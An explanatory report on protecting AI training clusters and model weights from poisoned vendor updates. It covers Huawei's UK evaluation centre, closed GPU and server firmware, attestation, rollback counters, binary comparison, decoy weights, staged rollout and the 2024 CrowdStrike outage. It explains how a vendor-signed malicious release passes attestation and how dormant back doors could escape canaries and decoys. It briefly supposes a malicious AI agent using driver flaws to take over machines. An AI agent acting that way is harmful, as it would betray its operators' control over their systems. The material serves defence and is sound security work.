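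Huawei's fixes sometimes introduced new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line broadband products. Huawei patched them by the agreed date, but the patch added a command that could switch off the product's extra layers of protection. An operator who rushed to install the patch without reviewing it would also have installed this new weakness.

Customers also received different software. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately. Huawei told the centre that the versions came from a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this and so could not rely on tests done abroad. A poisoned release made for one customer is especially dangerous because nobody else will examine it.

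### Poor engineering and the question of a back door

The board found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and more the following year. But the NCSC said in both the 2019 and 2020 reports that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". It blamed basic engineering and security failings, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. It also knew of no case of anyone exploiting the vulnerabilities in Britain.

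In the 2019 report, the NCSC warned that nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury was the source of the programs in British networks. The reviews therefore could not rule out a back door added during the build, like the one in Orion. The NCSC's opinion concerned the cause of the defects it knew about. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went well beyond the board's finding when he claimed in the company's reply that the report attested that its equipment had no back doors. A failed match is also no evidence of sabotage when the vendor's untampered builds differ too.

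Guo also argued that no other technology company had opened its source code to such strict review. This is a fair point, because the public learned about Huawei's faults only after the company agreed to inspections. Other vendors' build systems might look just as bad if outsiders spent years examining them.

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering. After the 2018 report, it promised to keep improving its processes, according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, it said it took the concerns "very seriously" and pointed to a company-wide programme with an initial budget of $2 billion. The NCSC called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified, and a year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan. In 2020, however, Huawei fixed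 all the vulnerabilities the centre reported.

### US sanctions

Sanctions did more to change Britain's policy than the failed matches between source code and binaries did. The United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019. The restrictions also covered the centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and they delayed some of its testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the US export restriction list.

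Huawei also began replacing American components with parts from elsewhere, so the centre had to spend more time analysing hardware. When the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July the UK government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

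### Source access without repeatable builds

With source access, about 40 expert posts and the support of an intelligence agency, the centre found hundreds of flaws, so its reviews were worth doing even when the source and the binary did not match. But it could not connect most of the reviewed code to the installed programs, because only Huawei could repair its build process. A customer negotiating for source access should therefore also ask for the complete build environment, and should not pay for a long review until the vendor has demonstrated a repeatable build. As the board pointed out, even a perfect match would not show that the code was good.

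An AI developer dealing with a chip vendor would have some advantages over the centre. It could run one driver release on every machine, whereas the centre had to cover dozens of products and several operators. Accidental flaws would also matter less in an isolated cluster than in a public telephone network. But chip vendors keep much of their code closed, so the developer would first have to get the access that Huawei granted from the start. It also could not threaten to exclude the vendor from a national market. And it would need to work faster. A review every two years might be enough for some telephone equipment, but a developer that updates its drivers several times a year would have to match source code to binaries again before each installation.

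## Closed-source drivers, libraries and firmware

The Huawei centre could read the code it evaluated, but an AI company that buys accelerator servers gets much of their low-level software as compiled files without source code. The company cannot read what changed in a new version or rebuild the files from source, so it needs other ways to decide whether to install an update.

### Source access in one server

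The table describes a server with NVIDIA GPUs. BMC is short for baseboard management controller, and UEFI is the standard type of boot firmware.

| Part | What it can do | How updates arrive | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel modules | Control the whole operating system | NVIDIA driver release | Published, and customers can compile it |
| GPU system firmware | Control the GPU and the memory that holds the weights | Partly in the driver release, partly as a file for the card's flash memory | Closed |
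| User-space driver | Read everything in the program that uses the GPU | NVIDIA driver release | Closed |
| CUDA libraries | Read everything in the program that uses the GPU | NVIDIA's package repository, container images or PyPI | Mostly closed |
| Network card firmware | Read unencrypted traffic, and often the server's memory | Image file from the card maker or server maker | Closed |
| BMC firmware | Restart the server, choose what it boots from and install other firmware | Image file from the server maker | Usually closed, though an open version (OpenBMC) exists |
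| UEFI firmware | Run before the operating system and alter it as it loads | Image file from the server maker | Usually closed, but built on open code (EDK2) |

The kernel modules are the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. NVIDIA used to ship them only as compiled files but now publishes their source code with every driver release, and its Blackwell and later GPUs work only with these open modules. The installer includes compiled copies, but a cautious operator can leave those out and compile the published source, as long as its version matches the rest of the driver. Reviewing the source is harder, because NVIDIA publishes each release as one large change without the individual commits that led to it.

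The rest of the driver is still closed. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* recommends open kernel modules with closed user-space components for production use. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines the GPU features that protect data from the server's own operating system. The kernel module was the only component with public source code, so the researchers pieced the rest together from scattered documents and experiments, and had to speculate about the parts they could not test.

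Many separate pieces of firmware also need checking. The update guide for NVIDIA's DGX H100 server has procedures for the BMC, boot firmware, network cards, storage drives, internal switches and power supplies. It lists four firmware bundles with 2025 version numbers. RAND called network cards and GPUs a large gap in source code auditing, and publishing the kernel modules has closed only a small part of it.

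### From a hardware key to remote attestation

Hardware makers sign firmware so that a device can reject forgeries. The check starts with a key inside the chip.

1. During manufacture, the maker stores its public key, or a digest of that key, where software cannot change it. It also gives each chip a secret identity key and a certificate that vouches for it.
2. The maker signs each firmware release. The device checks the signature before it installs or runs the release.
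3. As the device starts, each piece of code computes the digest of the next piece before running it. A protected part of the hardware, the root of trust, keeps these digests, which engineers call boot measurements.
4. Another computer, the verifier, sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs the number and the measurements with its identity key. An attacker cannot reuse an old answer, because the number would be wrong.
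5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.

The last two steps are remote attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* stresses that the verifier must grant or withhold something based on the result, because a failed check protects nothing if it is only recorded in a log that nobody reads. For example, a cluster could withhold the key that decrypts the weights if the check fails.

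Some devices check more than the signature. NVIDIA says its ConnectX network cards also reject firmware made for a different model and any version on a list of forbidden versions.

The code that checks firmware updates can also be flawed. In September 2025 Supermicro disclosed a vulnerability that let an attacker bypass the validation of BMC firmware updates. The official record lists the possible technical impact as total, but lists no known exploitation.

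The SL5 draft requires accelerators to accept only manufacturer-signed firmware, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the firmware implements all the accelerator's other protections, so anyone who can change it can turn off memory isolation, encryption and attestation. They also want continuous attestation, with logs that reveal tampering.

Thiergart and colleagues found that current accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both itself. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Customers cannot add these features later, so the researchers advise AI companies to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

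### Why a vendor-signed poisoned release passes

Let *F* be a firmware file, H(*F*) its digest, and *R* the set of reference values. The device and the verifier together accept *F* if

the vendor's signature on H(*F*) is valid, and H(*F*) is in *R*.

A forger without the vendor's signing key fails the first test. An attacker who has stolen only that key passes the first test but fails the second. Such a theft is realistic, since a ransomware group published firmware signing keys stolen from the computer maker MSI in 2023.

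An attacker inside the vendor's build system can get a poisoned file past both the signature check and the comparison with reference measurements. The vendor signs the file, as SolarWinds did, and then computes the reference value from it, so the file's measurement matches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that NVIDIA both vouches for its network devices and supplies the "Golden Measurements" that verifiers compare them with. For GPUs, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a verifier that fetches the reference files from NVIDIA's service and checks that their versions match those on the GPU.

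NVIDIA's attestation also does not check the kernel driver directly, so the operator has to measure the driver separately, as part of the operating system. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its flash firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

If an operator keeps its own set *R*, containing only the releases it has approved, attestation works like a digest pin for firmware that is already running. It would reveal if an insider had installed a different genuine version. NVIDIA's design for network devices allows customers to build their own verifiers.

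This takes some maintenance, because measurements can change without tampering. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off a channel, which alters the values that attestation checks. Drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12 can then fail attestation. An operator who has pinned one of those drivers would have to investigate false alarms or upgrade.

ConnectX cards can enforce a pin at installation. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a customer can put its own public keys into the firmware and re-sign each image. A card that accepted only the customer's keys would reject even a genuine NVIDIA release until the customer had signed it. The running firmware must already accept the key used to sign any new image, so a customer would probably need help from NVIDIA or the server maker to install the first image signed with its own key. The customer's signing key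 would then need as much protection as the vendor's.

### Anti-rollback counters

To stop an attacker from reinstalling an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw, many devices store a minimum security revision, *m*, and install a release with revision *s* only if

*s* ≥ *m*.

The value of *m* can only increase. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, written for its small Jetson computers, explains that such a counter is typically a row of fuses. Software can change each bit from 0 to 1 but not back.

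Rollback protection conflicts with pinning. Suppose an operator has pinned version A, which has revision 3, and then installs version B, which has revision 4. The device raises its minimum revision to 4. A week later, researchers find a back door in B. The operator can change the lockfile back to A, but the device will reject A because its revision is too low. The operator has to keep running B, switch the machine off, or wait for a clean release with revision 4 or higher. An attacker who wanted to cause damage could give a malicious release the highest possible revision, so that devices that installed it would reject every clean version the vendor had made.

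Intel's update tool for its network cards raises the minimum firmware version a card will accept only if the operator adds an option to the command. Intel advises using that option only when the operator is certain that nobody will need an older version. An operator can therefore run a new release for a few weeks before raising the minimum. Until then, an attacker with enough access can reinstall the old version, which seems a reasonable risk in an isolated cluster. If another vendor's update raises the minimum automatically, the operator should find out before installing it and keep some machines on the old version.

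Devices may soon offer less choice about rollback protection. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data centre hardware, published security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the requirements make rollback protection mandatory. They also require quantum-resistant signatures, a sensible precaution now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced weaknesses in some current cryptography.

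Rolling back firmware can fail for other reasons too. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX H100 and H200 warns that after installing firmware bundle 26.07.2, operators cannot reinstall the retimer firmware from an earlier bundle, even though its version is the same in both. Retimers are chips that clean up fast electrical signals. The same page explains that operators must update the whole GPU tray at once, so they cannot apply a fix to the GPU alone and leave the rest of the tray unchanged. On the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA tells administrators to clear a database after every BMC downgrade because the old version cannot read the new format.

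Delaying updates too long can also make later ones harder to install. H100 firmware older than version 1.1.2 must be updated to 1.1.2 before it can be updated to a newer release, and Supermicro tells customers to ask its support staff for the file. Since February 2026, NVIDIA has signed new firmware for its BlueField-3 network processors only under a 2023 Microsoft certificate. A server whose boot firmware still trusts only the 2011 certificate may not load the card's start-up program. An operator should therefore store intermediate releases in its mirror and test the order of updates, or an urgent fix may not install.

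### BMC, UEFI and GPU flaws

An operator who pins a version also keeps its flaws. For example, a flaw in BMC firmware from AMI, which supplies many server makers, had the maximum severity score of 10 and let attackers bypass the login. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* reported that they could then take over the server, modify its firmware or damage the motherboard. AMI released patches in March 2025, and CISA confirmed attacks in June. A 30-day wait before installing the patches would have ended about two months before CISA's warning, but an operator who updated firmware once a year could easily still have been running the flawed version.

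In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further BMC flaws in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that scans had found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. A cluster's BMCs should never be exposed this way, so an outsider would first need access to the management network to attack them.

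GPU drivers accumulate flaws even faster. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA published 98 flaws in its GPU display driver, including its kernel layer and firmware, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and the rest medium. The total covers both Windows and Linux, so no single cluster had all 98. Isolation helps less here than with a BMC, because engineers and AI agents run their own code on the GPUs every day. A malicious engineer or agent, or an attacker who controls one of their programs, could use a driver flaw to take over the whole machine.

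In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in EDK2, the open-source code on which most manufacturers base their server UEFI firmware. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, explains that an attacker could use the flaw to run malicious code while a server starts. The attack works only with certain network boot settings, lasts a few moments and has to be tuned to the hardware. Large clusters are more exposed than offices because they often start their machines over the network. Operators who do not need the vulnerable settings can turn them off and take more time over the update.

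### Comparing binaries and watching a test machine

An operator without source code can still compare the compiled files of two releases. An analyst unpacks both and lists the files whose digests differ. For each changed program, a tool such as BinDiff translates the machine code into readable instructions and matches functions with the same structure. The analyst then reads only the functions that are new or different. Attackers use the same method on security updates to find the flaw the vendor fixed.

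Comparing releases works best for finding additions that stand out, such as a new network address or a function that reads files it doesn't need. Orion's back door would have appeared as a new class in one library, although the attackers had named it to look like SolarWinds' own code. Harmless changes can easily hide a smaller malicious one, and a new compiler version can alter almost every function. If a release changed 2,000 functions and each took half an hour to check, one comparison would take 1,000 hours. Language models can do a first pass much faster. Makers encrypt some firmware, which makes this kind of comparison impossible.

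No public study appears to have measured how often binary comparison finds a planted back door in GPU firmware. A suspicious difference is a good reason to reject a release, but finding none is weak evidence that the release is clean.

The operator can also install the release on an isolated machine and record what it does. A BMC is easy to observe this way because, as TechSpot describes, it has its own operating system and network address. A recorder on the network switch captures everything the BMC sends, and the BMC's firmware cannot tamper with the recording. A GPU is harder to observe because it works mostly through the server's memory.

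A back door may stay dormant until it detects its target. Testers can make it more likely to act by setting the clock forward several months, using the same machine names as the real cluster and storing fake weights that look like a valuable model. Any odd behaviour is then valuable evidence. A month of normal behaviour shows that the release works and contains no malware that acts regardless of its target, but a back door as selective as Orion's would probably have passed too.

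### Contracts and outside audits

A large customer can ask to read the source code under contract, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little bargaining power.

An audit by a third party is easier to obtain, because the vendor shows its code to one reviewer rather than to every customer. OCP started a programme for this in 2023, called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the side of NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts. The reviewer works out which attacks the device should resist, then examines it in up to three stages:

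| Scope | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that could compromise a single component, including by reading its source code |
| 2 | How components interact, and which of them trust each other |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack, such as disturbing the chip's power supply |

These reviews find real problems. On one device, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, so an attacker could have used one to attack the other. On another device, it quickly showed that physical interference could plausibly bypass the signature check at start-up.

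A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result, and nothing from it becomes public unless the vendor asks. Each report covers one firmware version of one product. For the next release, the vendor describes the differences and the reviewer concentrates on the new features. A review would miss a back door added during the build unless the reviewer also rebuilt the firmware.

Audits and attestation are therefore more useful together. Attestation shows that a device is running a particular firmware version, and the audit shows that a competent outsider has examined that version. Microsoft says the reviews provide assurance about the firmware whose measurements a device reports. It also reported that AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a public audit summary, for its MI300X GPUs. AMI (2025) has had its firmware audited twice. NCC Group published its full report on Caliptra, an open design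 for a root of trust. Customers with a choice of hardware can favor products with a recent report, which would encourage other vendors to publish theirs.

### Open firmware

OpenBMC gives customers the source code of a complete BMC system. They can read it, remove features they do not need and compile it themselves. But if a server runs only BMC images signed by its maker, customers cannot install their own builds, so they should negotiate control of the signing keys when they buy the hardware.

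Open-source code also has flaws. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain higher privileges. The EDK2 flaw was also in open-source code. But customers who can compile the firmware can apply a fix without waiting for the server maker, and can check that the update contains nothing else. No open-source replacement for the firmware and user-space driver of NVIDIA's current data centre GPUs can run NVIDIA's CUDA libraries.

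### Restricting what a device can reach

Limiting what a device can reach reduces the harm from a poisoned release. Operators can do this without first finding the back door, so it suits components they cannot inspect.

BMCs are the easiest to restrict. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive in the data centre and isolating it. After the AMI flaw, Eclypsium, a firmware security company, advised customers to list all their BMCs and review how these are separated from other networks. In a cluster that holds weights, BMCs should have no route to the internet or to each other, and should accept connections only from a few administrators' machines. A back door in one BMC could still damage its server, but attackers would find it hard to send it commands or use it to reach other machines.

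The operator can encrypt data before it reaches a network card, so that the card's firmware handles only encrypted data. The IOMMU, a unit in the server's processor, can also limit which parts of memory each device may read. This limit depends on the operating system and boot firmware setting it up correctly, and some fast networking features need wide access to memory.

GPU firmware is the hardest to restrict, because the GPU needs the unencrypted weights to do its work. The operator can only control the GPU's output, by limiting its connections to other devices and relying on the enclave's bandwidth cap, and these measures do not prevent sabotage.

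## Staged rollout, and updates that vendors push past it

A staged rollout can limit the harm from accepting a bad update. The operator installs the update on a few machines first, then adds more in steps if nothing goes wrong. This catches crashes and slowdowns well, but it is poor at catching malicious code that waits for a particular target. It also works only if the operator controls when each machine updates, and some vendors send updates straight to customers' machines.

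### From one test machine to the whole fleet

Engineers often call the first small group the canary and the later groups rings. They let each group run for a set time, called the bake time, before updating the next. The table gives a possible schedule for a cluster of 10,000 servers, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | Machines | Bake time | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test machine | 1, without weights | 1 day | The update installs, the machine restarts, and going back to the old version works |
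| Canary | 20, with at least one of each hardware type | 7 days | No more crashes, errors or odd network connections than on 20 similar machines with the old version |
| First ring | 500 | 7 days | Normal speed and results on real but unimportant jobs |
| Second ring | 2,500 | 3 days | The same, on larger jobs |
| Whole fleet | The rest | None | Monitoring continues |

The waits add up to 18 days on top of any cooldown, so urgent fixes need a shorter schedule.

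If a check fails, the rollout software should stop the rollout and restore the old version. The operator has to keep that version in the mirror and test the restoration beforehand, because firmware with an anti-rollback counter may block it. Rollback can't recover stolen weights or repair a model that trained with faulty arithmetic. To repair the model, engineers have to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from before the update. If 10,000 accelerators had been training for two weeks since that checkpoint, about 3.4 million accelerator-hours would be wasted.

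### One training job, one version

Large training jobs don't fit this schedule well. In synchronous training, each accelerator calculates how the weights should change based on its own share of the data. The accelerators then combine their results over the network, and none can start the next step until this is done. Different versions of the communication library may fail to work together, and different versions of a numerical library may round differently. Engineers therefore usually keep the driver and libraries identical on every node (server) in a job, so they can't move a running job to a new driver 1% at a time.

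The operator can stage the rollout by job instead. Small experiments move to the new version first, then medium-sized jobs, and finally the main training run, which stops at a checkpoint and restarts with every node updated. Servers that run finished models for users are easier to update in stages, because each small group of them works independently. But they also hold weights, so they are a bad place to try an untrusted driver.

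Before switching the main run, engineers can start two short runs from the same checkpoint, one on the old version and one on the new, and feed them the same data in the same order. If the update doesn't change the arithmetic and the software is set up to give repeatable results, the weights should match exactly. When an update changes the rounding, as many do, engineers can only check that the difference is small, and a careful saboteur could hide an error within it.

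Rare faults also matter more in a synchronous job, because one failed node can stop all the others. Suppose an update makes each node crash once every 1,000 days on average. Ten test nodes running for a week would have about a 7% chance of even one crash. A job with 10,000 nodes would have about ten crashes a day.

Ordinary hardware failures make such a fault harder to see. If nodes already crashed at that rate before the update, 100 updated nodes would average 1.4 crashes in a week, while 100 nodes on the old version would average 0.7. Telling these apart reliably would take many more machines or a much longer wait, which is one reason to have large rings.

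### How many test machines are enough

Let *p* be the share of machines on which an update visibly misbehaves during the bake time. If the operator picks *n* test machines at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals the problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share affected (*p*) | 1 test machine | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Machines needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 5 |
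| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

For small *p*, the last column is roughly 3/*p*. A handful of machines can catch an update that breaks half the fleet, but catching one that breaks 1% of it takes hundreds.

The formula assumes that test machines are chosen at random, which they rarely are. If a fault affects only servers with a certain network card, and no server in the test group has that card, then *p* is zero for that group however large it is. The canary in the schedule above therefore includes every hardware type.

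The same thing happens with malicious code that acts only on machines holding weights. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 servers hold weights and the code acts on all of them. In a random sample of the fleet, *p* could be as high as 20%, and at that rate ten machines would have an 89% chance of revealing the attack. But a sensible operator keeps weight-holding systems out of the early stages to protect them. On the remaining machines *p* is zero, so the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is also zero, no matter how many machines are tested or for how long.

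Putting a few real weight-holding systems in the canary would make *p* greater than zero, but if the code steals weights, one machine with a full copy may be enough. The theft may also go unnoticed, since copying a file causes no crash. So *p* has to mean the share of machines on which the code does something the operator's monitoring would notice.

### Decoy weights

A safer option is to put decoy weights on the rollout's test machines, as is done on the isolated machine for testing closed firmware. The operator installs the usual training or serving software, then watches for anything that reads the decoy weights without a reason or tries to send data out.

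How convincing a decoy must be depends on how the malicious code identifies its target. If the code checks only file listings, a file of random numbers with the right name and size would be enough. If it runs the model on a test question, the decoy would have to be a working model, such as an old one the company has already published. The code might also count the accelerators in a job and act only above 5,000. A job that large is expensive to imitate, although the operator could try to make a small test network report a larger size than it has.

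Let *c* be the chance that the decoy fools the code at all, and let *p* now be the chance that code which has been fooled reveals itself on any one decoy. If the decoys are identical, *n* of them catch it with probability

*c* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

With *c* = 50% and *p* = 20%, ten decoys catch the code 45% of the time, and a thousand catch it only 50% of the time. After the first ten or so, varying the decoys or making them more realistic helps more than adding more. Code that stays dormant past the bake time, or waits for an outside signal, would escape every decoy.

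RAND recommends a related trap from SL3 upwards. The security team puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to use, and an alarm goes off if anyone opens it. Most employees should not know which traps exist. RAND notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective. Some of that doubt may not apply to decoy test machines, because the operator installs the suspect update on them directly, whereas an intruder has to find a trap on the network. But an attacker with help from an insider could learn how the decoys differ from the real machines, so secrecy seems just as important for them.

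### Gold images

During a staged rollout, parts of the cluster deliberately run different versions, which makes it easier to overlook a machine running unapproved software. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a check for this. The security team keeps a "gold image", a read-only copy of all approved software that affects the security of the weights, together with its digests, and frequently compares the software in use with it. A mismatch may mean a break-in or just a mistake, and RAND wants the team to correct it either way, because small mistakes also weaken security over time.

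RAND designed the check to keep weights secret, but suggests that an operator could extend it to protect the integrity of the wider system. On a training cluster, the extended check would also need to cover the numerical libraries, since a changed library could sabotage a run without touching any security software.

While an update is being rolled out, there are two approved images, so the check has to compare each machine with the one it should have at that stage. A machine in the last group that already has the new version is a warning sign, even if the version is genuine. The checking program should read the disk from outside the machine or rely on attestation, because malicious code that controls the operating system can return false digests. Comparing files on disk also misses code that exists only in memory.

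Like a digest pin, a gold image can't expose a poisoned release that the operator has approved, but it is more useful against updates that arrive without approval. If a vendor replaces a file on a running server, the next comparison with the image will find the change. Security programs make this harder because their vendors may replace detection files often. An operator who excludes those files from the comparison to avoid constant alarms also stops checking what the vendor sends.

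### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

Files of this kind caused one of the largest computer failures ever. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor, the part installed on each customer's machine, includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel. The driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. A serious error in a kernel driver stops the whole computer.

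CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new sensor versions, which contained code, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. "Rapid Response Content" contained patterns of behaviour for the existing code to look for. CrowdStrike sent it from its cloud in small "channel files", without staging it. The table draws on CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and the fuller *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that followed.

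| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Sensor 7.11 adds a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data |
| 5 March | The template passes a stress test, and CrowdStrike sends out the first pattern based on it, in Channel File 291 |
| 8–24 April | Three more patterns follow and work normally |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike sends out two more patterns, and Windows machines begin to crash |
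| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are online again |

The crash happened because the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July had a specific condition in that field. When the sensor tried to check it, it read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

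Several checks could have caught the miscount. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that validated new channel files compared them with the template's definition, which also listed 21 fields, so it accepted the faulty pattern. The sensor didn't check that the 21st value existed before reading it. CrowdStrike relied on the March stress test and the success of earlier patterns, and did not run the new patterns in the sensor before sending them out.

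The faulty CrowdStrike file was available for 78 minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and media companies. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not restart those that had already crashed.

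Many cautious customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the newest. These settings applied only to sensor versions, so their machines received the new channel file at the same time as everyone else's. Staying a version or two behind didn't avoid the flaw either, because every version from 7.11 onwards had it, and 7.11 had been out for 142 days. A customer with a four-month cooldown on sensor versions could still have been running the faulty code when a channel file only minutes old triggered the flaw.

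A staged rollout would have worked very well here. A machine with the faulty file crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the pattern covered, so *p* was close to 1 and a single test machine would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, it could have limited the damage to about 85,000.

A channel file can change what privileged code does, even though CrowdStrike stresses that the file is configuration data and not code. The failure was an accident. CrowdStrike reports that outside reviewers confirmed the flaw did not let anyone write to arbitrary memory, so someone who had taken over the channel could have used the flaw to crash machines, but probably not to run code on them. The failure did not affect Linux machines, which make up most AI clusters. But a cluster on any operating system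 has the same kind of unstaged channel if its security agent takes files directly from the vendor.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

Within weeks, CrowdStrike corrected the count, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added non-wildcard tests for every field. It also began staging channel files, so a new file now goes to a canary group and then through successive rings, with a bake time after each.

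Customers also got more control. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, and "content pinning", which locks a machine to one version of the detection content. A customer can now treat these files like any other update, but delaying them means recognising new attacks later. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and switch itself into a safe mode.

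Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects, according to its report *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). This should reduce accidents across the industry. It protects less well against an attacker inside the vendor, who could choose which customers receive a malicious file or write one that does nothing in the early rings.

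Microsoft has also built a way for security programs to work outside the kernel, where a crash is much less likely to stop Windows. It became generally available on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* schedules the first Falcon version that uses it for early 2027, along with a preview for Microsoft's own Defender. CrowdStrike describes the new system as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" it already provides, so its kernel driver will probably remain. In 2025 CrowdStrike argued that it still needed kernel access because attackers operate in the kernel too.

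Some of the improvements give outside software new ways to reach a machine. With "quick machine recovery," Microsoft can send repairs to computers that can't start, which would have been very useful in July 2024. Administrators of business versions of Windows can decide whether to enable it. In May 2026 Microsoft began to deliver updates for Defender's attack detection separately from the monthly Windows updates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). Machines connected to Microsoft's update service get them automatically. An administrator who stages the monthly updates should check that the Defender updates follow the same schedule.

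RAND asks for commercial endpoint security software even at SL1, but from SL3 it also requires that no third-party service have access to the weights. A security agent that runs in the kernel and takes instructions from its vendor's cloud arguably has that access, so the two requirements can conflict on systems that hold weights. The operator can largely avoid the conflict by choosing an agent that works without a connection to the vendor, and by passing the agent's code and detection files through the mirror and the same rollout stages as other software.

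### Updates to managed cloud services

A company that rents its cluster has less control, because the cloud provider runs some of the software. In a managed Kubernetes service, the provider operates the control plane, the part that decides which containers run on which nodes. Anyone who controls the control plane can usually start a program on a machine that holds weights. The nodes are often virtual machines, which share physical servers under a program called a hypervisor. The provider also updates the hypervisor and the servers' firmware. A malicious hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory unless the hardware encrypts it.

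Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) publishes detailed rules on which upgrades customers can postpone. A maintenance window is a recurring period in which automatic upgrades may happen, and an exclusion is a period in which they may not. A release channel determines when new versions arrive and how long Google supports them. Minor versions bring new features, and patches mostly bring fixes. The table is based on Google Cloud's *Maintenance windows and exclusions*.

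| Change | Can the customer delay it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| New minor version of the control plane | Yes | The end of support for the current version, or up to 90 days later in an emergency |
| Patch to the control plane | Yes, by excluding all upgrades | 90 days per exclusion |
| New version on existing nodes | Yes, on standard clusters | The end of support |
| Control plane repairs | No | |
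| Maintenance of the cluster's state database, where Google uses Spanner for it | No | |
| Maintenance of the physical host | Not with GKE's settings | Customers can choose the time for some machine types |
| Fix for a critical security flaw | Usually | Google may override the customer's settings |

GKE customers can't block upgrades forever by setting one exclusion after another. They can have at most three exclusions that block all upgrades, and these must leave at least 48 hours open for maintenance in any 92-day period. A reply in the forum thread *Unintended force GKE cluster Control plane upgrade before EoL* confirms that customers can suspend control plane upgrades but can't disable them.

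A ninety-day delay is longer than most known poisoned updates went undetected. It would have avoided the back door in xz, but not the one in Orion. However, the customer can't use the time to examine Google's control plane software.

Customers have more control over node upgrades. Google Cloud's *Upgrading clusters* explains that they can turn off automatic upgrades and install each version by hand after testing it, as long as they do so before support ends. Google also lets customers arrange clusters in a sequence, so that a test cluster can receive each upgrade before the main one. In Autopilot, GKE's more automated mode, nodes always follow the control plane's version, so Autopilot is a poor choice for systems that hold model weights.

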